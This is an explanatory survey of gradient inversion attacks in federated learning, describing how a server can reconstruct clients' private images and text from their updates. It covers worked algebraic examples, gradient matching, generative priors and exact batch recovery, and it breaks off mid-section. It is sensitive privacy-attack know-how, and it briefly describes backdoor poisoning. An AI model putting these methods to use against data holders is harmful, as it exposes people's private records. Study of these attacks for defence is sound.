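# Gradient inversion in federated learning, as an attack on clients and as a tool of the server's defence

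## What does a client share in federated learning, and why can it reveal data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without collecting that data in one place. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own examples and sends a central server an update, which is a list of numbers for changing the model. The server combines the updates into a better model and sends it out again. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and proposed that phones could jointly train language and image models while people's messages and photos stayed on their phones.

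Much of federated learning's appeal is privacy, since the server never receives the raw data. But a client computes its update from its private examples, and the update can contain a lot of information about them. Gradient inversion methods reconstruct training examples from an update. *SoK* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these attacks, reviewed 107 publications from 2016 to 2025 and found that the attacker in this literature is mainly the server. A server may also want to reconstruct examples for defence, because some clients may send harmful updates and a server with no data of its own has little to test the model on.

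### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical one. The server picks some of the available clients. A phone, for instance, might be available only when it is idle, charging and on free wi-fi. The chosen clients download the model's current weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. Each client computes an update on its own data and uploads it. The server combines the updates, sometimes without waiting for the slowest clients, changes the shared model and starts the next round. A model trained on phones typically needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, which take one to ten days.

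What a client computes depends on the algorithm. The simplest choice is a gradient. Training tries to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and for each weight the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Moving every weight a small step against its gradient therefore lowers the loss. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), each client computes one gradient on its local data and sends it, and the server takes the step:

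$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} g_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights in round $t$, $g_k$ is the gradient from client $k$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The fraction $n_k/n$ is the client's share of all the training examples, so clients with more data have more influence on the update.

FedAvg (federated averaging) leaves more of the work to the clients. Each client takes many small steps on its own copy of the model, and the server averages the resulting weights, again giving more weight to clients with more data. McMahan and colleagues set the amount of work with three parameters: the fraction $C$ of clients that take part in a round, the number $E$ of passes each client makes over its data, and the batch size $B$. A client with 600 examples that makes five passes in batches of 10 takes 300 steps before it sends anything. The aim was to save bandwidth,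 because phones compute quickly but upload slowly. In their experiments, FedAvg cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with ordinary synchronized gradient descent.

The algorithm also affects what the server can work with. Under FedSGD the server has an exact gradient, computed at weights it sent to the client. If the client returns its new weights instead, the server can recover the gradient by subtracting them from the old weights and dividing by the learning rate. Under FedAvg the server sees only the client's final weights, not the intermediate ones.

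### A few organisations or millions of phones

Researchers distinguish two settings for federated learning. Cross-silo training involves a small number of organisations, typically between 2 and 100 according to Avent and colleagues, which are identifiable, stay online and take part repeatedly. Cross-device training uses phones or other small devices, in populations of a million to ten billion, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round. A given phone will probably contribute to a model only once.

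The best-known working systems are cross-device. Google has used federated learning in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple has used it for keyboard suggestions and for recognising the phrase "Hey Siri". Cross-silo training attracts interest in medicine and finance, where law or confidentiality keeps records apart, but adoption has been slow. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) gives medical records as the classic case, because there may be many patients in total but no single health system holds most of their records. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had worked on such projects. They talked less about algorithms than about trust between organisations, unclear legal requirements and the difficulty of getting partners to join.

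For gradient inversion, the practical difference is how often the server receives updates from the same client. An attack that needs several updates from one victim works far better against a group of hospitals than against a large number of phones. The setting also matters for attacks by clients, because one dishonest organisation among ten can send a harmful update in every round, while one dishonest phone among millions may have little effect.

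### Why a gradient carries data

McMahan and colleagues argued that sharing updates helps protect privacy. A client computes its update from its data, so by the data processing inequality, the update cannot contain more information than the data. They expected that it would generally contain much less. But the inequality only sets an upper limit, so an update could still contain all the information in the data. A single artificial neuron is enough to show that this can happen.

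A neuron takes a list of input numbers $x$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with one further number, the bias $b$, and outputs the total as its prediction $p$. Suppose that training uses the squared loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - y)^2$, where $y$ is the target, the correct answer. Write $e = p - y$ for the error. The rules of calculus then give

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = e\,x_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = e.$$

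The gradient for each weight is the error times the matching input, and the gradient for the bias is the error alone. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient therefore gives the exact input.

Suppose a client has the input (2, −1, 3) and the target 1, and the model is linear with weights (0.5, 1, 0) and a bias of 0. The prediction is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 0 × 3 = 0, so the error is −1. The client sends the weight gradients (−2, 1, −3) and the bias gradient −1. The server divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient and recovers the private input, (2, −1, 3). Because the server also has the model's weights and bias, it can repeat the prediction, get 0, and subtract the error, which equals the bias gradient, to find that the target was 1. The method fails only if the prediction is perfect, because the error and all the gradients are then zero.

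The same reasoning holds for other loss functions and for layers with more than one neuron. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, state it for the first layer of a larger network in which every neuron receives the full input. The error is replaced by the rate at which the loss changes with that neuron's total. This rate is a factor of both gradients, so it still cancels. Many networks use the ReLU function, which sets a neuron's output to zero whenever its total is negative. Such a neuron has zero gradients and reveals nothing through this division, but any neuron with a positive total can be used.

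*Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017) was an early warning that an update could leak local data to a server that otherwise behaves properly. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) then proved a broader result about fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before. If a network has such a layer with biases, and only fully connected layers come before it, the gradients uniquely determine the network's input, whatever the loss function, as long as some part of the loss derivative at each of these layers is non-zero. The proof recovers the input to the layer with biases, uses that to recover the input to the layer before, and so on back to the network's input.

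Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and have a fully connected layer only at the end. Division at that last layer recovers only the processed features that reached it. These usually carry some information about the picture, but an attacker who wants the pixels generally has to search for them by gradient matching.

### What happens with two examples

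Clients normally compute a gradient over a batch of examples, and this makes the division much less useful. Add to the example above a second input, (0, 4, 1), with a target of 2. The same neuron predicts 4, so the error is 2, the weight gradients are (0, 8, 2) and the bias gradient is 2. If the client adds the two sets of gradients together, it sends (−2, 9, −1) for the weights and 1 for the bias. (Averaging them halves every number and leaves the ratio unchanged.)

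| | Weight gradients | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (2, −1, 3), target 1 | (−2, 1, −3) | −1 | (2, −1, 3) |
| Input (0, 4, 1), target 2 | (0, 8, 2) | 2 | (0, 4, 1) |
| Both together | (−2, 9, −1) | 1 | (−2, 9, −1) |

The ratio is now (−2, 9, −1), which matches neither input. It is the sum of the two inputs, each multiplied by its error (−1 for the first and 2 for the second), divided by the total error of 1. The server cannot recover the inputs from the update alone, because the update has four numbers and the two examples contain eight unknowns (three input values and a target each). It cannot even tell that there were two examples, because a single input of (−2, 9, −1) with a target of 7 would have produced the same update.

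A real layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and each one mixes the same inputs with different weights, which gives an attacker many more equations. Some neurons may also respond to only one example in the batch, and for those the simple division works again. Several methods use these facts to recover whole batches exactly.

A gradient that mixes several examples can also reveal data without being separated into individual examples. McMahan and colleagues described this in a footnote to the paper that introduced federated learning. Suppose a model's input has one entry for every word in a dictionary, with a zero for each word the user did not type. A weight gradient is the error times the input, so the gradients for unused words are zero, and the non-zero ones show which words the user typed. Adding up many messages hides which message each word came from, but not which words were used.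 McMahan and colleagues thought the sum of many gradients from a dense image network would be harder to attack, but noted that attacks were still possible.

Local steps on their own protect the client's data less than one might expect. Suppose that the client holds only the first example and takes two FedAvg steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The first step moves the weights to (0.7, 0.9, 0.3) and the bias to 0.1. This overshoots, giving a prediction of 1.5 and an error of 0.5. The second step moves the weights back to (0.6, 0.95, 0.15) and the bias to 0.05. The server receives a total change of (0.1, −0.05, 0.15) in the weights and 0.05 in the bias, and dividing the first by the second still gives the input, (2, −1, 3), because every step moved the weights along that input. With several examples, the inputs are harder to recover, because the errors change from step to step and the server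 does not receive the intermediate weights at which the client computed them.

### Attackers, attacks and protections

How much a server can learn depends partly on whether it tampers with the model. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the updates. In Geiping and colleagues' version, it may store and analyse each client's updates separately but may not modify the model. A malicious server may, for example, send out weights chosen to make the updates reveal more. Carletti and colleagues call these the passive and the active server. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) also counts eavesdroppers on the connection and curious clients as possible attackers. Curious clients receive the combined model and can try to recover data from it.

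A common protection against such observers is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many clients' updates. But the sum is itself a gradient over a larger batch, and Huang and colleagues note that a server can still try to invert it.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the output of a computation, usually by means of random noise. Formally, a randomized procedure $A$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one client's records and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

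$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A(D') \in S) + \delta,$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy.

Clients can also be attackers. In a poisoning attack, they send harmful updates, either by corrupting their training data or by altering the update directly. A backdoor attack is a poisoning attack that plants a hidden trigger and leaves the model's other behaviour intact. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that works normally, except that it labels a green car a bird when the picture contains a small visual mark.

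The server's usual defence is robust aggregation, which uses rules for combining updates that limit the influence of outlying or harmful ones. If five clients propose changes of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 50 to some weight, the average is 11.2, but the median is 2. Such rules generally need to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. They also tend to miss backdoors, since a backdoored update can look much like an honest one. The specialised backdoor defences that Avent and colleagues surveyed needed a close look at the training data, a separate set of similar data, or full control of training, and a federated server may have none of these.

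## How does gradient matching reconstruct a client's examples?

Gradient matching is a search. A server that receives a client's gradient also has the model that produced it, so it can compute the gradient that any invented example would give. It starts with an arbitrary example, compares the two gradients, and changes the example until they agree. For an image, the procedure is:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values, and either guess its label or work it out from the client's gradient.
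2. Run the shared model on this image and compute the gradient of the loss, as the client did with the real one.
3. Measure the distance between this gradient and the client's.
4. Calculate how the distance would change with each pixel, and move all the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the distance stops falling.

Ordinary training keeps the examples fixed and changes the weights. Gradient matching keeps the weights fixed and changes the example. In symbols, the server looks for

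$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; D\big(\nabla_w L(x, y),\, g\big) + \lambda R(x),$$

where $g$ is the client's gradient, $\nabla_w L(x,y)$ is the gradient of the invented input $x$ with label $y$, and $D$ measures the distance between the two. $R$ is an optional penalty on inputs that look unlikely, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The main attacks differ in their choice of $D$ and $R$ and in where they search for $x$.

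We can follow the search on the single neuron from the previous section, which has weights (0.5, 1, 0) and a bias of 0. The client's input was (2, −1, 3), and it sent the weight gradients (−2, 1, −3) and the bias gradient −1. Suppose the server already knows that the target is 1 and starts from the guess (0, 0, 0). The neuron predicts 0, so the error is −1, the weight gradients are all 0 and the bias gradient is −1. The squared distance to the client's gradient is 2² + 1² + 3² = 14. It falls fastest in the direction (2, −1, 3), so a small step moves the guess to (0.1, −0.05, 0.15) and reduces the distance to about 12.6. A second step of the same size reduces it to about 11.3. Only the true input has a distance of zero, and with small enough steps the search ends there.

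In this case the server could have found the answer immediately by division, but the search only requires computing gradients, so the server can also try it on convolutional networks.

### Matching the whole gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, turned this search into an attack that needs no information beyond the model and the gradient. Their distance is the squared difference between the two gradients, and they adjust the input and the label together:

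$$\hat{x}, \hat{y} = \arg\min_{x,\,y} \left\| \nabla_w L(x, y) - g \right\|^2$$

Step 4 of the search differentiates a derivative, so the model needs smooth second derivatives. Zhu and colleagues used ResNet-56, a convolutional image classifier with 56 layers, but replaced its ReLUs with smooth sigmoids and removed its strides, which make filters skip over pixels. The weights were random, as before training. They used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates how the distance curves from recent steps, and ran 1,200 iterations on pictures of digits, house numbers, everyday objects and faces. The mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between a recovered pixel and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.03. An earlier attack that used a generative model had errors above 0.2.

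The attack also worked on text. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, so Zhu and colleagues searched for embeddings and then looked up the nearest words. They tested the attack on the language model BERT with three sentences from a conference website, and after 30 iterations the recovered sentences were close to the originals.

Batches were harder to reconstruct than single examples because the order of the examples does not affect their average gradient. A batch of eight therefore has 40,320 equally good solutions, one for each ordering. Zhu and colleagues found that the search converged much better when it changed one example at a time. Even so, the attack worked only for batches of up to eight images and resolutions of up to 64×64 pixels.

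### Reading the label from the signs

The search often settled on the wrong label. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that the server does not need to search for it. A classifier usually turns its outputs into probabilities $p_i$, one for each class, and trains with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class $c$. The derivative of this loss with respect to output $i$ is

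$$g_i = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i = c \\ p_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the derivative $g_i$ is negative for the correct class and positive for all others. If a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first class is correct, the derivatives are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The client does not send these derivatives, but it does send the gradient for the last-layer weights of each class $i$, which is $g_i$ times the outputs of the layer before. ReLU and sigmoid never produce negative outputs, so only the correct class has negative weight gradients.

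Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with random weights and 32×32 images. Over 1,000 runs the rule always gave the right label, while Deep Leakage from Gradients gave it in 90% of cases for digits, 83% for CIFAR-100 (a set of small photographs in 100 classes) and 79% for faces. Knowing the label also made the search for the image faster and more accurate. The rule works at any stage of training, but only on the gradient of a single example.

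*See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) extended label recovery to batches. In an average gradient, the positive values from other images can cancel the negative ones, but the negative values are usually much larger in magnitude. The method takes the lowest weight gradient for each class and chooses the classes with the lowest values. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it found 99.5% of the labels in batches of 8 and 98.1% in batches of 96, when no two images in a batch shared a label. Many later attacks assume that the server knows the labels.

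### Matching the direction

Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that worked on ordinary networks with ReLU, including trained ones. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits an example, while its direction carries more information about the example itself. Their method compares only directions, using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and adds a penalty called total variation:

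$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x \in [0,1]^n} \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w L(x,y),\, g \rangle}{\|\nabla_w L(x,y)\|\,\|g\|} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

"Inverting Gradients" (Geiping et al., 2020) added a penalty on total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels and so is high for noise and low for smooth pictures. It also replaced L-BFGS with Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, and gave Adam only the sign of each pixel's derivative.

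The table gives reconstruction quality as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, averaged over 100 single images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. For pixels between 0 and 1, PSNR equals $10 \log_{10}(1/\mathrm{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared error, so an MSE of 0.1 gives 10 decibels and an MSE of 0.01 gives 20.

| Network | Squared distance, L-BFGS | Cosine distance, total variation, Adam |
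|---|---|---|
| Small smooth network, untrained | 46.3 | 18.0 |
| Small smooth network, trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| ResNet, untrained | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

The older method was almost perfect on the kind of network it was designed for and failed on the trained ResNet. In a smaller test on ten images with a trained ResNet-18, the full method reached 20.1 decibels. Going back to the squared distance lowered this to 15.1, and going back to L-BFGS lowered it to 5.1. Removing total variation barely changed the result (20.0), so the improvement came from the new distance and optimiser.

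Geiping and colleagues also recovered recognisable ImageNet photographs, one at a time, from a trained 152-layer network. Some objects appeared twice or in the wrong place, and the attack recovered almost nothing of a picture of a black swan. When they averaged the gradients of 100 small images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed the object. The method became a common baseline for later attacks, and some servers have since adopted it for defence, as a later section describes.

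### What the quality scores miss

In these tests, the reconstructions from the trained ResNet looked better than those from the untrained one, although their PSNR was about six decibels lower. PSNR compares each pixel with the pixel at the same position, so a sharp picture shifted slightly to one side can score worse than a blurry one.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches instead of single pixels. For two patches $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

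$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. This rewards matching brightness, contrast and pattern, but it still compares patches at the same position and takes no account of what the picture shows.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, reported that PSNR and SSIM often disagree with people about which of two images is closer to an original. Their alternative, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), runs both images through a neural network and compares the features inside it. The survey *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) gives a formula for it, which in simpler notation is

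$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(a,b) = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{i,c} \Big( v_{l,c}\,\big[f_{l,i,c}(a) - f_{l,i,c}(b)\big] \Big)^2.$$

Here $f_{l,i,c}(a)$ is the feature that channel $c$ of layer $l$ computes at position $i$ of image $a$, $N_l$ is the number of positions in the layer, and $v_{l,c}$ sets how much the channel counts. Lower scores mean greater similarity. Two pictures can have similar features without showing the same individual, so an attack that produces a convincing dog can get a good LPIPS score even if the client's photograph showed a different dog.

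None of these scores tracks human judgement closely. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) attacked 14 classifiers and tested whether five people could still recognise what each reconstruction showed. They ranked the classifiers by how much they leaked, according to the people and according to each score. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, SSIM reached 0.29, LPIPS 0.40, and the best score they tested, which compares whole sets of images, 0.56. A network that looks safer by SSIM may therefore leak more recognisable content. Sun and colleagues also trained their own measure, SemSim, on the human answers. It matched people's judgements much better, but it needs such answers for training.

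### Many inputs, one gradient

Even a perfect match does not guarantee the right image, because different inputs can have the same gradient. Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, called such inputs twin data and traced them to the shape of the loss. In a ReLU network without biases, trained with the logistic loss for two classes, making an image $t$ times brighter multiplies every layer's output by $t$, including the score $s$ that the model gives the correct class. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the layer's input, which is also multiplied by $t$, and to the slope of the loss, which has size $1/(1+e^s)$ and shrinks as the score rises. At certain values the two effects cancel, so an image with a score of 0.5 and a copy about five times brighter, with a score of about 2.5, have exactly the same gradient.

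If the brighter copy has pixels above the maximum value, the server can reject it. This is a simple use of prior knowledge, meaning anything the server knows about the data apart from the gradient.

*APRIL* (2021), a study of vision transformers, reports that twins can occur even when the gradient contains more numbers than the image. These networks cut an image into patches and add position embeddings, which encode where each patch belongs. Without position embeddings, gradient matching on handwritten digits produced twins even though the attacker matched 7,123,210 gradient values. With them, 6,533,002 values were enough to avoid twins, so the result depended on which gradients the attacker had rather than how many.

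In practice, different inputs with nearly the same gradient are a more common problem than inputs with exactly the same gradient. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the gradient of one image with the gradient of a batch that contained it. The cosine similarity rose from about zero, when no other image in the batch had the same label, to 0.95, when four images in the batch had that label. If one image explains the gradient almost as well as four do, the search can match the gradient closely without finding the other three. They also found that gradients of different images become more similar as a model trains, which makes matching harder.

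### Batch statistics as a clue

Total variation is a weak form of prior knowledge, because a great many wrong images are smooth. Yin and colleagues used a stronger one in their attack, GradInversion. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using its mean and variance over the batch. The model stores running averages of these statistics, and in some systems clients also report the exact values for their own batches. GradInversion penalises invented images whose statistics differ:

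$$R_{\mathrm{BN}}(x) = \sum_l \left\| \mu_l(x) - \mu_l^{*} \right\|_2 + \sum_l \left\| \sigma_l^2(x) - \sigma_l^{2*} \right\|_2$$

Here $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(x)$ are the means and variances of the invented batch in layer $l$, and the starred values are the known ones.

GradInversion also runs several searches at once from different random starts. Convolutional networks respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears, so the searches tend to find the right features in slightly different places. The attack aligns the candidate images, averages them and penalises candidates that are far from the average.

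Yin and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 with a batch of eight 224×224 ImageNet photographs. They first applied the earlier attacks to the same task.

| Method | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, the starting point | 10.0 | 1.35 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10.3 | 1.32 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 11.7 | 0.75 |
| GradInversion, with the model's stored statistics | 11.2 | 0.63 |
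| GradInversion, with the batch's exact statistics | 12.9 | 0.48 |

The best PSNR is only three decibels above noise, but the reconstructions showed clear detail from the individual photographs. Much of the gain comes from the exact statistics, and a later section covers how often a server would have them.

Yin and colleagues reconstructed images from batches of 48 and looked up the original photograph most similar to each reconstruction. In about 28% of cases, it was the one the client had used. The share nearly doubled for batches of the images with the largest gradients in their classes, so some images are at much higher risk than others.

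### Generative models

A generative model, which produces new images similar to those it trained on, can supply much more detailed prior knowledge. In *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. The server adjusts the latent code, rather than the pixels, until the generated picture's gradient matches the client's. This leaves far fewer values to search for. One of the GANs they mention uses 100 latent numbers to generate a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values.

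The generator may not be able to produce the client's exact image, so after searching the latent code, Jeon and colleagues also adjust the generator's weights to fit the gradient more closely. They tested this on an untrained ResNet-18 with batches of four ImageNet pictures, scaled down to 64×64 pixels. Geiping and colleagues' method reached a PSNR of 13.8 decibels and an SSIM of 0.25. Searching the latent code alone gave 14.3 and 0.31, and the two stages together gave 15.6 and 0.39. Adjusting the weights without first searching the latent code gave a worse LPIPS than Geiping and colleagues' method.

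However, a generator can fill gaps in the gradient with invented detail. Guo and colleagues found that attacks which search only the latent code recover images with the right kind of content but not the original pixels. These attacks also need a generator trained on data similar to the client's. Jeon and colleagues had earlier avoided this requirement by training a generator from the gradients that a server collects over many rounds. *GIFD* (2023) also searches the generator's intermediate layers, to get closer to the original pixels and to work better on data unlike the generator's training data.

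More recent attacks use diffusion models and related methods, which learn to turn noise into images in many small steps. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the client's gradient to guide each step, and targets gradients that clients have protected by adding noise.

*Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield, 2026) uses a generative model to penalise unrealistic images, not to generate the reconstruction. Flow matching trains a network $v(x,t)$ to predict how an image $x$ should change at time $t$ on its way from noise to a realistic picture. A realistic picture needs little correction, so a large $v$ is a sign that an image looks wrong. The attack searches the pixels as usual, with cosine distance and total variation, and adds the penalty $\|v(x,t)\|^2$. The gradient still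 determines the content of the image.

On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network early in training, this reached a PSNR of 20.9 dB and an SSIM of 0.62, compared with 18.3 dB and 0.56 for the best earlier attack in the comparison. On the 64×64 images of Tiny-ImageNet, the lead was much smaller, at 15.5 dB against 15.2 dB. The comparison also illustrates the problem with LPIPS. A GAN attack that generated images of the right class, but not the client's images, beat one of the pixel-based attacks on LPIPS but lost to it on PSNR.

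Baglin and colleagues conclude that an attacker does not need a generative model trained on the client's kind of data. Their CIFAR-10 result somewhat supports this, since they trained the flow model on ImageNet. Their Tiny-ImageNet result is weaker evidence, because that dataset is a subset of ImageNet.

### How far the newest attacks reach

Larger batches and higher resolutions both give the search more unknowns. Guo and colleagues derived a bound on the error after $I$ iterations:

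$$\|\hat{x} - x^*\|_2 \le \left(1 - \frac{m}{m+M}\right)^{I} \|\hat{x}_0 - x^*\|_2 + \frac{\sqrt{2BCHW(m+M)}}{m}\,\kappa$$

Here $x^*$ is the true batch, $\hat{x}_0$ is the starting guess, $B$ is the batch size, $C$ is the number of colour channels, and $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width. The constants $m$ and $M$ describe how sharply the matching objective curves, and $\kappa$ limits how much its gradient differs between rounds of training. More iterations shrink the first term but not the second. The second term grows eightfold when the batch goes from one image to 64, and sevenfold when the images go from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels.

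The proof assumes that the objective is shaped like a single bowl, which is not true of gradient matching on a deep network. The formula therefore explains the trend better than it predicts the error. Guo and colleagues found the trend in experiments with Geiping and colleagues' method, but the network also mattered a great deal. One image was harder to reconstruct from a ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from the smaller ResNet-18.

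Some training methods also give the server less to match. In low-rank adaptation, clients start from a large pretrained model and train only a few small added matrices, so they send gradients only for those. Guo and colleagues could still reconstruct small images from these gradients but did poorly on high-resolution ImageNet photographs. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks vision transformers trained this way by searching over the latent codes of a generator pretrained on public data.

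The attacks that reconstruct the largest batches clean up a rough reconstruction during or after the attack. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a public dataset that resembles the client's data. The server computes updates on these public images, attacks its own updates to get noisy reconstructions, and trains a diffusion model to turn each one back into the original image. When the server attacks a real client, the model removes the noise that the attack typically leaves. This improved reconstructions by up to 46% on DreamSim, a newer measure of how similar two images look to people.

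In one example, Carletti and colleagues reconstruct a batch of 256 photographs at 224×224 pixels from the gradient of VGG-16, an older convolutional network. The attack they improved first separates the mixed gradients of a fully connected layer into features of the individual images, then searches for pictures that have those features. This result is far beyond the limits of search alone, and *ARES* (2026) still describes matching attacks as often effective only for small batches and fairly simple images.

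## When can a whole batch be recovered exactly?

Gradient matching approximates a client's examples, whereas exact recovery solves for them algebraically. A server that leaves the model unaltered can sometimes recover a whole batch exactly from a single FedSGD gradient. For images, the network needs a fully connected ReLU layer that receives the images directly and has many more neurons than the batch has images. For text, the total length of the batch must stay below a limit that depends on the size of the model.

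### Isolated samples

The division from the first section still works on a batch if exactly one example activates a ReLU neuron, meaning it makes the neuron's total positive. Researchers call such an example an isolated sample.

A layer can isolate only the examples at the vertices, or corners, of the batch's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the examples. A neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ is active for the inputs with $w \cdot x + b > 0$, which all lie on one side of a flat boundary. To isolate an example, this boundary must separate it from the rest of the batch. That is possible only for a vertex, because any flat boundary that cuts off another example also cuts off at least one vertex.

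Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi cite a 2025 proof by Diana and colleagues that an attack relying only on isolated samples cannot recover more examples than the batch's convex hull has vertices. For $B$ examples spread evenly over a ball in $F$ dimensions, the number of vertices grows like $B^{(F-1)/(F+1)}$. With two input features this is the cube root of $B$, so a batch eight times as large has only about twice as many vertices. The bound is therefore restrictive for tables with few columns. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the exponent is very close to 1, and nearly every image in a batch spread this evenly could be a vertex.

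Even if an image is a vertex of the batch's convex hull, the network must also contain a neuron whose boundary separates it from the other images. If each neuron had an independent 50% chance of being active for each image, the chance that a given neuron was active for exactly one of 100 images would be $100/2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{-28}$. Even when Boenisch and colleagues (2023) altered the weights to make neurons fire rarely, their attack recovered only about half of a batch of 100 with 1,000 neurons.

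### Subtracting what the server already knows

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi found a way past the convex-hull bound. Once the server knows an example exactly, it can compute that example's gradient and subtract it from the client's. This may leave some other neuron with only one unknown example. Their attack, which they call peeling or the cascade, repeats the following steps:

1. Divide each neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient to get one candidate per neuron, and merge candidates that are the same.
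2. Run the model on each candidate and look for a label that would produce the bias gradient the client sent.
3. Accept the candidate if a label fits, and reject it otherwise.
4. Compute the gradient of all accepted examples, subtract it from the client's gradient and return to step 1 with what is left.

The attack stops when no new candidate passes.

For example, suppose each input has two numbers and the client's batch contains P = (4, 0) with target 1, Q = (2, 1) with target 0, and R = (0, 2) with target 1. Q lies halfway between P and R, so it is not a vertex and no neuron can isolate it. The network's prediction is the sum of the outputs of three ReLU neurons with weights (1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1) and biases −3, 0 and 1. The loss is the squared loss from the earlier examples, and the server knows that every target is 0 or 1.

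The model predicts 6 for P, 3 for Q and 3 for R, so the errors are 5, 3 and 2. For every neuron it activates, each example adds its error to the bias gradient and its error times its input to the weight gradients. The client sends the sums to the server.

| Neuron | Activated by | Weight gradients | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | (20, 0) | 5 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | P, Q | (26, 3) | 8 | (3.25, 0.375) |
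| 3 | P, Q, R | (26, 7) | 10 | (2.6, 0.7) |

The server does not know which examples activated which neurons, so it must test all three ratios. For (4, 0), the model predicts 6, so the error would be 6 with target 0 or 5 with target 1. The bias gradient is 5, so the server accepts the candidate with target 1. For (3.25, 0.375), the model predicts 4.5, so the error would be 4.5 or 3.5, but the bias gradient of neuron 2 is 8, and the server rejects the candidate. It also rejects (2.6, 0.7), whose error would be 3.6 or 2.6, not 10.

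P activates all three neurons, so the server subtracts (20, 0) from each neuron's weight gradient and 5 from its bias gradient. Neuron 2 is left with a weight gradient of (6, 3) and a bias gradient of 3, and their ratio is (2, 1). This is Q, and the model predicts 3 for it, so its target is 0. Neuron 3 still mixes two examples, and its ratio, (1.2, 1.4), fails the test. After the server subtracts Q's contribution, neuron 3 has (0, 4) and 2, which gives (0, 2). This is R, with target 1, and subtracting its contribution leaves a gradient of zero. The server could recover Q because removing P made Q a vertex.

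### Finding the label in a classifier

A real classifier uses the cross-entropy loss, and the same test works there. Let $v_{kj}$ be the weight from neuron $j$ to the output for class $k$, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives class $k$. If a single example with label $y$ activates neuron $j$, the neuron's bias gradient is

$$h_j = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_k p_k v_{kj} - v_{yj}\Big).$$

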